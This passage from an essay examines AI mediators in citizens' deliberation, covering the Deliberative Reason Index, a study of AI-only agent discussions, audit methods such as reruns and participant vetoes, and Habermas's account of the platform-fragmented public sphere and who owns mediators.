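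Suppose the mediator's drafts always connect concern for small shops with introducing the tax slowly, and never with having no tax. Dev cares about small shops, so he comes to see a slow introduction as the shopkeeper's option and moves it up his ranking. His preferences become more like Ana's, and the correlation rises from −0.1 to 0.3. Every number in the table could be the same as when Dev changed his mind after hearing Ana's reasons.

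Niemeyer and colleagues add that there is nothing wrong with accepting an expert's framework after reflection. That is fair, and Dev might examine the slow introduction and decide that it would protect his shop. But the index only shows that his preferences now fit his considerations, not who connected them or whether he checked the connection.

The index is also limited to the statements in the survey. If none of them mentions wages, residents may score high without considering wages. Flechtner acknowledges that the index is also "silent on power" and on forms of communication such as the stories that Young defended.

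An experiment could help identify the mediator's influence. The council could randomly assign some groups to a mediator that links small shops to a slow introduction, some to one that links them to compensation, and others to an ordinary discussion among residents. If the score rises in all the groups but people who care about shops come to favour whichever policy their mediator suggested, the mediator supplied the connection. If they favour the same policy in all the groups, including those with only ordinary discussion, their own reasoning is the better explanation.

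### What models do when they deliberate alone

Flechtner uses the index to study groups made up only of AI agents. He reports 1,980 runs in which five agents answered a survey about a topic twice. The runs covered 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, 11 model configurations and three sets of instructions, with five repetitions of each combination. In a third of the runs, the agents had no discussion between the two surveys. In the rest, they discussed the topic for two rounds.

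A program that scores justification, respect and engagement gave the agents' discussions an average of 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for human discussions in a Europe-wide deliberative poll. But the agents' DRI rose by only about 0.03 when the instructions spelled out how to deliberate well, while people's had risen by about 0.10 on the same topics. Whether the agents' small rise is reliable depends on the statistical test. The agents did best on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on Swiss healthcare and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, where people's values conflict more.

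The agents also disagreed much less than people at the start. The average distance between members' survey answers was about 6.5 for agents and 18.8 for people. Discussion reduced this distance by 1.2 among people but increased it by 0.3 to 0.4 among agents.

Some of this follows from the design. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with randomness set to zero, so they were unlikely to disagree much. Agents that start close together also have little room to converge. But even groups that mixed models from different companies started at only about 9.5, half the human figure. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave each agent a viewpoint drawn from real participants' answers. This made the groups more diverse than the human ones, but their DRI did not improve.

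Flechtner's results are good evidence that talk can be polite and well justified yet involve very little joint reasoning. They are also a reason for councils not to replace residents with simulated ones. The results come from models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their makers have since replaced, so later models might do better.

They say much less about models that mediate between people. Dev and Ana already disagree, so a mediator doesn't have to invent a disagreement. It could help them understand each other even if five copies of it would have nothing interesting to discuss. Flechtner doesn't claim otherwise. He calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined", meaning either reasoning or skilful wording could explain it.

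He also doubts that the machine can predict people's rankings well, because ordinary models give less coherent answers to DRI surveys than people do. This point is weaker, because Tessler and colleagues trained a separate model on people's actual rankings, and a system can learn to predict what people prefer without having coherent preferences of its own. Flechtner is also too hopeful in suggesting that a DRI-type test could settle the matter, since a mediator that supplied the frame might raise the DRI score as well.

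### Running the process again

A more direct check is to keep the residents' comments the same, change the mediator and see whether the result changes. The council must save the comments, the instructions, the exact model version and all the drafts so that the auditor can repeat the process.

She should begin by repeating it without changing anything, since a model may write a different draft each time. Suppose ten identical runs all recommend the tax, and five of them include help for small shops. She now knows that the recommendation is stable and that the help for shops depends partly on luck. She can then change one thing at a time:

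1. **The model.** She uses one from a different company, with the same instructions.
2. **The wording.** She rewrites the instructions without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "find common ground" with "find a statement that everyone could accept".
3. **The order.** She shuffles the comments.
4. **The aggregation rule.** She keeps the candidate drafts and selects among them by a different rule.

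For the last of these, Zaghouani proposes a weighted formula that combines predicted endorsement with his measures of coverage, minority views and erasure. He wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on a permitted range for each weight before the discussion starts. The auditor could rerun the selection at both ends of each range. If the tax is selected at one end of a range but not the other, whoever sets that weight decides the outcome.

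Two drafts can make the same recommendation in almost entirely different words, so she should compare what they recommend the council do, under what conditions, and whose reasons they rely on. People should make this comparison rather than a language model, because Zaghouani cites evidence that language models overrate other models' answers. The people comparing the drafts shouldn't know which version produced which.

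Suppose ten runs with a second model also recommend the tax, but none mentions small shops. If the two models were equally likely to mention them, a split as uneven as five to none would occur only about 3% of the time. The choice of model therefore probably affects whether shopkeepers get help. Neither model is necessarily biased, since the comments may support both versions. But the residents should decide for themselves whether to help shopkeepers, and the council should not claim that the group agreed on it.

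A result that is stable across models is weaker evidence if the models resemble one another, as Flechtner's mixed groups suggest they do. The auditor could therefore add a few drafts by people from different sides of the argument. She can't rerun a live discussion from its transcript, because what residents said next depended on what the facilitator had just written. She would have to assign new groups at random to different facilitators, as the charity experiment did.

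Reruns test the mediator's output but not its effect on readers. To test that effect, the council could recruit 200 more residents and show each of them one of two drafts at random. Both drafts are well written and use reasons from the original comments, but one says the council should introduce the tax next year and the other says it should not. If 70 of the first 100 residents sign their draft and 65 of the second 100 sign theirs, at least 35 in every 100 would probably have signed either draft (70 + 65 − 100). Those residents' signatures would show very little about their views on the tax. The council should explain the test afterwards and not count any of its signatures as support for either position.

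### Letting participants reject the result

The people whose views the statement reports can check it by reading it and refusing it, and no rerun can replace that check. Zaghouani would require their explicit approval and give them a right to veto the result, but a council still has to decide who holds the veto. If any one resident can block a statement, a manager from the bottling company can block all of them, but if blocking takes a majority, the statement may include Dev in a "We" that he rejects.

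The two powers can be separated, so that a majority could reject the whole statement, while any one resident could withdraw from it and add a sentence explaining why. If Dev withdrew, the text would have to read "Four of the five residents support", with his reason printed below. The others could then make their statement even if the manager or Dev objected, but they could not speak for either of them.

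Refusing to sign must also be easy and have an effect. If the only alternative to signing is another hour of drafting, tired residents will sign. The council could promise that if residents reject the draft, it will publish their separate positions and still hold its decision meeting. It should also give residents a few days to compare the draft with the losing drafts and the original comments.

If nobody uses a right, the drafts may be good or people may not be reading them. To find out which, the auditor could tell residents in advance that some drafts will contain deliberate faults, then send one that drops a condition most of them had insisted on. If nearly everyone signs it, their signatures on the real draft are poor evidence of agreement.

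In the autocomplete experiments, people's attitudes still shifted after a warning, so residents who are told about a slant might still approve the result because they now share it. The right to reject a draft is therefore most useful when the draft misstates what residents think, and least useful when the mediator has already changed their views. Showing residents a rival draft would give them something definite to compare, which a general warning does not, but the experiments did not test whether that works better.

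### What each side would conclude from a pass

Suppose the forum does well on these tests. The reruns all recommend the tax, few people sign the contrary draft, and residents who talked without a mediator reach similar conclusions. Everyone had a real chance to refuse, and four of the five signed.

A follower of Habermas could then say that the agreement probably rests on reasons and that the council may cite it as a reason for the tax, though a new objection could reopen the question. She would also want to know whether residents had been able to question one another, and who chose the tests. The choice of tests matters because staff who are deceiving themselves about their system could sincerely pick only the variations it was likely to pass.

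A follower of Foucault would conclude only that replacing this mediator with a similar one would have made little difference. That might even make the case more interesting to them. If every model and every group treats a tax on drinks as the natural answer to bad diets, they would want to know how it came to seem natural and who benefits when people discuss drinks instead of pay. They would also ask whether the residents could change places with the council, for instance by ordering a test of its reasoning.

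He would be wary of the test as well. Flechtner warns that making a measure a condition for approval can change what people regard as good deliberation. If the council must reach a DRI of 0.6 before it can act, facilitators may coach residents to give consistent answers, and someone who is honestly torn will look like a problem.

Niemeyer and colleagues compared several features of forums and found that group building had the strongest link with a higher DRI. At the upper levels of group building, participants worked out their own rules for the discussion. The comparison covers only 16 forums, which differed in other ways too, so it does not prove that writing the rules made people reason better. But the five residents could easily try it by spending their first half hour deciding how the mediator should treat objections and what would make them reject its draft.

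## Placing the forum in a public sphere fragmented by platforms

Suppose the five residents write their own rules, reason well and sign a statement in favour of the drinks tax. The town's other 19,995 residents will pay the tax too, but they never heard Dev explain what it would do to his shop and never had a chance to refuse the draft. Many will first see the statement as a screenshot in a group chat, with a caption that attributes it to the council's AI and claims that everyone in town wants the tax.

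The five also brought opinions. Ana has read about children's teeth in an online parents' group for years, and Dev has watched a video about shops that closed after a similar tax abroad. The forum can test such claims if one of its members knows enough to challenge them, but whether anyone does depends on what people in the town read and watch.

The public sphere is the network of media, associations and conversations in which citizens form public opinion. Habermas's *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022) gives it an essential but limited role in democracy. All adult citizens can take part in it, but parliaments, governments and courts make the binding decisions. The public sphere produces competing public opinions, which citizens draw on when they vote. If he is right, the residents' statement is one contribution to the town's argument about the tax, and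 the council can't present it as the town's conclusion.

### From coffee houses to platforms

Habermas became known in 1962 for a history of the public sphere. In feudal Europe, princes, nobles and the Church displayed their power to people who were not supposed to answer. In the eighteenth century, private citizens began to read periodicals and argue about public affairs in coffee houses. *Political Deliberation vs. Social Media Branding in Crisis-Prone Capitalist Democracies* (Hofmann, 2023) repeats the book's account of how readers of a London weekly delivered letters to the editor by throwing them through the jaws of a lion's head at Button's Coffee House. The editor printed some of the letters and the customers discussed them, so it was easy to see when a private letter became a public contribution.

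The book also describes a decline that Habermas called "refeudalisation". Fuchs (2026) explains in *Reason and Communication* that large companies and political organisations came to dominate public opinion through advertising and public relations, and displayed their prestige much as princes had. Habermas therefore did not think the public sphere was healthy before the internet. A council could add to this older problem by using its forum mainly to show how popular its plans are.

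Habermas's 2022 article begins with editors. Journalists check, select and organise the material that parties, lobbyists, public relations agencies and campaigners push at the public. No newspaper has final authority over what is true, but by reporting and correcting the news every day, the media maintain a picture of the world that most people assume others accept too. A resident who disagreed with the local paper about the tax at least knew what her neighbours had read.

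Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube connect users with one another and give them an empty space to fill. Their owners do not answer for the content as a publisher would, and Habermas calls them intermediaries "without responsibility".

Platforms turn every user into an author. Habermas sees the appeal, because this seemed to fulfil the old promise that all citizens could take part. He mentions the Belarusian women who used online networks to help them protest against President Lukashenko, though radical right-wing groups use the same networks. But people have to learn to be authors. Printing made everyone a potential reader, and he asks how long it then took until everyone could read. People who post only to those who agree with them may never hear about gaps in their knowledge that they would notice if they took the role of author seriously.

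Communication then spreads without limit while splitting into closed circles. A group about the drinks tax can recruit members from three continents and still contain nobody who supports the tax. Habermas says these circles are neither private nor public, because they have the intimacy of letters but their members are writing to strangers. Members may come to regard newspapers and broadcasters as one more circle with its own interests. Habermas worries less about the number of false reports than about people losing any shared way to recognise them as false. The group that passed round the screenshot might never examine the residents' reasons, because its members think the council speaks only for the other side.

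Habermas gives an economic reason why this is hard to reverse. Platform companies profit by selling the data users leave behind for advertising. Newspapers also depend partly on advertising, but they have to attract readers with articles that meet standards of accuracy and relevance. As readers and advertisers leave, newspapers cut jobs, and they have not found a very successful way to sell digital editions while platforms offer information free. Those that survive compete for attention by offering more entertainment, emotion and personalities. Platforms can therefore worsen the news even for people who never use them.

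His remedy is to make platforms liable for the false information they spread, even when they neither wrote nor edited it. The press and broadcasters already have to correct false reports. He thinks competition law is the wrong tool for this, which makes sense because breaking up a platform would not make the resulting companies liable for what they spread.

Making platforms liable for false posts could lead them to delete true ones, a problem he does not discuss. Suppose a resident posts that the bottling company is dumping waste in the river. A newspaper could send a reporter to check, but a platform that might have to pay damages would find it cheapest to delete the post, whether or not it was true. A duty to correct proven errors would be safer than a duty to pay for every false post.

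### How well the diagnosis fits the evidence

Habermas relies on a long-running German survey that ends in 2020. Printed newspapers and magazines reached 60% of people in 2005 and 22% in 2020. Among those aged 14 to 29, the figure fell from 40% to 6%. People also read newspapers and magazines online, but only for about six minutes a day on average.

The same survey shows that the decline began before platforms. The reach of daily newspapers had been falling since television arrived, from 69% in 1964 to 33% in 2015. In a European Union survey from late 2019, 77% of people still named television as a main source of national political news, compared with 20% for social media. Habermas concludes that television and radio were still giving reliable information to at least three-quarters of the electorate. He admits that he lacks the data to test whether social media change how people see the public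 sphere.

News habits have changed since then. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 found that more Americans got news from social media and video platforms in a given week (54%) than from television (50%). Across the 48 markets it covered, 7% of people and 15% of those under 25 used AI chatbots for news each week. Both figures are probably higher now. Chatbots could divide the public further than online groups do, because two neighbours who ask about the drinks tax may each get an answer that nobody else reads.

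Research on echo chambers gives Habermas less support. A 2022 review for the Reuters Institute by Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues found that echo chambers are much rarer than people assume, with British studies putting about 6% to 8% of the public in partisan online news echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced what 23,377 American users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. This had no measurable effect on how extreme users' views were, how much they disliked the other side or whether they believed false claims.

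Three months may be too short to undo habits formed over years, and the experiment did not test whether users still thought of the public as something they shared. Habermas's more careful statements also concern only a growing minority who rely on social media, which is compatible with a figure of 8%. But elsewhere he writes as though echo chambers had drowned out the internet's whole democratic promise, and the evidence does not support that. Jungherr and Schroeder (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the public arena*, argue that his account misreads much of the research and overlooks how digital media have helped marginalised groups and exposed real grievances, though they mostly cite their own earlier work as evidence.

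The contrast between editors and platforms is also too sharp. Platforms ban users, remove posts and decide which posts to show first. Habermas partly concedes this when he says that their algorithms are far from neutral. His complaint makes more sense if it is that platforms select content without answering for what they select.

Organisations with editors can fail too. After the 2020 American election, a Fox News reporter used Twitter to correct President Trump's claims about rigged voting machines. Hofmann quotes a message in which one of the network's hosts, who had already dismissed the same claims in private, told another host that this had to stop because it was hurting the share price.

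Hofmann also looks for causes outside the media. In his reading of the article, crisis-prone capitalism is the necessary condition for the new decline, and social media's blurring of private and public is the sufficient one. To support the economic part, he cites the philosopher Richard Rorty, who predicted in 1998 that workers would look for "a strongman to vote for" once they saw that nobody was protecting their wages and jobs. Rorty wrote this before Facebook was founded in 2004, so he must have been observing something other than platforms.

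But "sufficient" is too strong for the other part, because it would mean that social media's blurring of private and public guarantees the decline. Habermas offers the influence of social media as a hypothesis, and he writes of the "limited contribution" that digital communication may make to a problem with several causes. If the residents distrust the council because it has broken its promises about rents for ten years, a better mediator will not restore their trust.

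### Separate groups that argue back

In 1990 Nancy Fraser criticised the 1962 book for assuming that one common public is better than several. In an unequal society, she argued, a single discussion favours people who already have status, so subordinated groups need places of their own, which she called "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example was the American feminist movement, with its journals, bookshops and conferences. Carmita Wood and the women who compared experiences with her needed such a place before they could make their case to the public.

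For Fraser, a counterpublic lets its members both withdraw to work out what they think and prepare to persuade everyone else. We can therefore judge a closed group partly by whether it ever tries to persuade outsiders. Habermas allows for counterpublics, since he mentions social movements that create them when the mainstream media are too narrow. He objects to groups that shut out dissenting voices and no longer believe in a public that includes everyone.

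The same group, such as Dev's trade association, could share a misleading video one day and send the council a well-argued letter the next. Fraser herself accepted that some counterpublics are hostile to democracy. Jungherr and Schroeder note that separate spaces help both minorities who want equal rights and extremists who want to mobilise in secret. They conclude that a society needs common and separate spaces at different times.

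This complicates Tessler and colleagues' plan to seat 1,000 residents at tables of ten. Random assignment guards against a small faction winning, but it also separates people who might need one another. If 30 of the 1,000 work nights, about three in four of them will sit at a table with no other night worker, and each might describe the closed shops as her own bad luck.

The council could let night workers meet first and join mixed tables afterwards. Meeting separately might harden their views, but the mixed tables would help with this because the night workers would have to explain their case to people who don't work nights. Officials could also favour their friends when choosing which groups meet separately. A rule that any ten residents may ask for a room and an hour with the mediator would reduce that risk.

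### A new editor or another intermediary

Fuchs records that Habermas died on 14 March 2026. Habermas's 2022 article does not discuss AI mediators, so anyone who applies it to them is extending his argument.

An AI mediator does some of what he valued in editors. It reads more comments than any citizen could, removes repetition and puts opposing positions into a text that everyone receives. This could be a gain for a town that has lost its newspaper, because supporters and opponents of the tax would at least read the same summary.

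But unlike the Habermas Machine, an editor can send someone to find out whether the shops in Dev's video really closed because of the tax. An editor can also publish a report that most readers will hate, whereas a system that selects drafts for endorsement will tend to avoid one. If the report turns out to be false, readers know which newspaper must correct it, but residents who find a mistake in a mediator's draft may not know whether to complain to the council, the software supplier or the company that trained the model.

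The case for holding a mediator's supplier responsible is stronger than the case for holding a platform's owner responsible, because the supplier's own system produces the draft, whereas users write the platform's posts. Habermas holds that platforms should answer for news they neither write nor edit. Anyone who accepts this should expect at least as much of the supplier, and of the council that publishes the draft. Habermas did not draw this conclusion himself, but it follows fairly directly from his view of platforms.

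The main danger may be central control, which Jungherr and Schroeder expect AI to strengthen, rather than fragmentation. They use the term "public arena" to study the media that host public debate without committing to Habermas's or anyone else's ideal of discussion. They say this arena should make society visible to itself by letting citizens see what politicians are doing, letting politicians see what citizens want, and helping citizens find others who share their concerns.

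AI could weaken this in several ways. A system that learns from past data tends to reproduce whatever was common in that data. Jungherr and Schroeder expect a model to translate a standard news story well but to lose the cultural references that give a group's complaint its meaning. Chatbots also answer questions themselves instead of sending readers to the newspapers that did the reporting, which deprives those newspapers of income. And if AI fills the open web with unreliable text, people may return to a few gatekeepers they trust. That might improve the quality of information, but it would make it harder for anyone the gatekeepers ignore to be heard.

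Jungherr and Schroeder based these predictions mostly on how such systems work. The evidence on mediators is mixed. Model summaries slightly underrepresented unusual opinions, but the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities extra weight. Designers can apparently counter the tendency towards the average, at least in the position a text takes. The result then depends on their choices, which supports the wider point about central control.

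The public could also split into separate groups while a few companies supply the text that all of them read. Suppose 300 councils buy the same AI mediator, which tends to turn complaints about low wages into requests for cheaper vegetables. Each council sees one slightly odd draft, and a national newspaper then reports that 300 towns want cheaper vegetables. A local auditor might not think one draft worth investigating, so someone would have to compare the comments and drafts from many towns to find the pattern.

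Jungherr and Schroeder's main demand is "assessability", meaning that outsiders can examine how a system works, who governs it and what effects it has. Publishing documents is not enough, because journalists, regulators and citizens also need the skills to ask the right questions. The effects of platforms are especially hard to judge, they add, since nobody has an objective list of the issues people would have seen without the algorithm. A forum is easier to assess if the council releases the residents' comments, because outsiders can then compare them with the draft.

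### Who owns the mediator

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so the Habermas Machine belongs to the company that also owns YouTube, one of the platforms Habermas criticises by name. Palomo Hernández asks why such a company would care about deliberative democracy. He suggests that research on a helpful machine works as marketing, because people who see AI as less risky will demand less regulation.

He infers this motive from Google's interests and does not show that anyone there had it. He also allows that the machine may simply come from a laboratory exploring what AI can do. The researchers published enough detail for critics like him to examine it, which is more than a council can expect from many suppliers. But ownership would matter even if everyone meant well. A town might use Google's mediator to discuss whether its schools should stop buying Google's software. If the draft favoured the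 software, residents who wanted to stop buying it would have good reason to doubt the draft, and the company's assurances would not remove that doubt.

Habermas's economic argument is a reason to ask how the supplier makes money. A mediator collects residents' opinions on a disputed question in their own words, and may also predict which statements each of them would accept. An advertiser or a political party might pay well for that data. Palomo Hernández does not claim that Google has sold any such data. Still, a council should forbid any use of the data outside the deliberation and set a date for deleting it, because the supplier may later change owners or need money.

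A supplier funded by the council's fees has less reason to sell data but more reason to please the council, which wants its consultations to go smoothly. The council also depends on the supplier. Hofmann compares social media companies to shopping malls whose managers can throw visitors out. The owner of a rented mediator could likewise change the model between consultations or withdraw the service. A council could avoid this by running a freely available model on its own computers, though the company that trained the model would still have shaped how it writes.

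Public ownership alone does not make a mediator's power legitimate. Jungherr and Schroeder explain that Habermas earlier considered the media's power legitimate only if they work independently of politics and business and regulate themselves by their own norms. A mediator run by the council fails this test because it belongs to politics, just as a company's mediator fails because it belongs to business.

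Public broadcasting is probably the best model. The public pays for it, and the law can stop the government from directing the programmes. A similar body could run mediators for many councils and refuse officials' requests to leave things out. It would still have to earn people's trust. Habermas considers Germany's main public channels reliable, yet in the 2019 European survey 39% of people doubted that public media were free of political and economic influence.

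### Taking the result back to the town

Designers often measure a mediator's scale by how many people can take part. Palomo Hernández points out that theorists of deliberation also ask whether a forum affects the wider public debate. Even a forum of 1,000 people would leave out 19,000 residents of this town. The Habermas Machine's procedure also ends when the group has chosen its statement.

The council could publish the residents' reasons, disagreements and original comments with the statement, then wait a month before it votes. Absent residents and local groups could object during that month, and the council would have to reply in public. It could also borrow a rule from the press by naming one person who must correct any error in the draft within a few days. Members of the screenshot group could then check what the five residents had said, though this would not persuade all of them.

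Some shopkeepers would rather hear it from Dev. He can tell them why he did or didn't sign, and answer questions that a published statement doesn't cover. This is slower than sending everyone in town a link, but many shopkeepers who ignore the council will listen to someone who has as much to lose as they do.

People also need to see that taking part makes a difference. Habermas describes a vicious circle in which poorer citizens stop voting because nothing in their lives improves, and parties then neglect them because they don't vote. Forums could lose participants in the same way. If the cleaner explains that no shop is open when she finishes work, and two years later the tax is in place but there is still no shop open at that hour, she will probably ignore the next invitation. Others like her will probably do the same, leaving the mediator with comments only from people the council already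 serves well.
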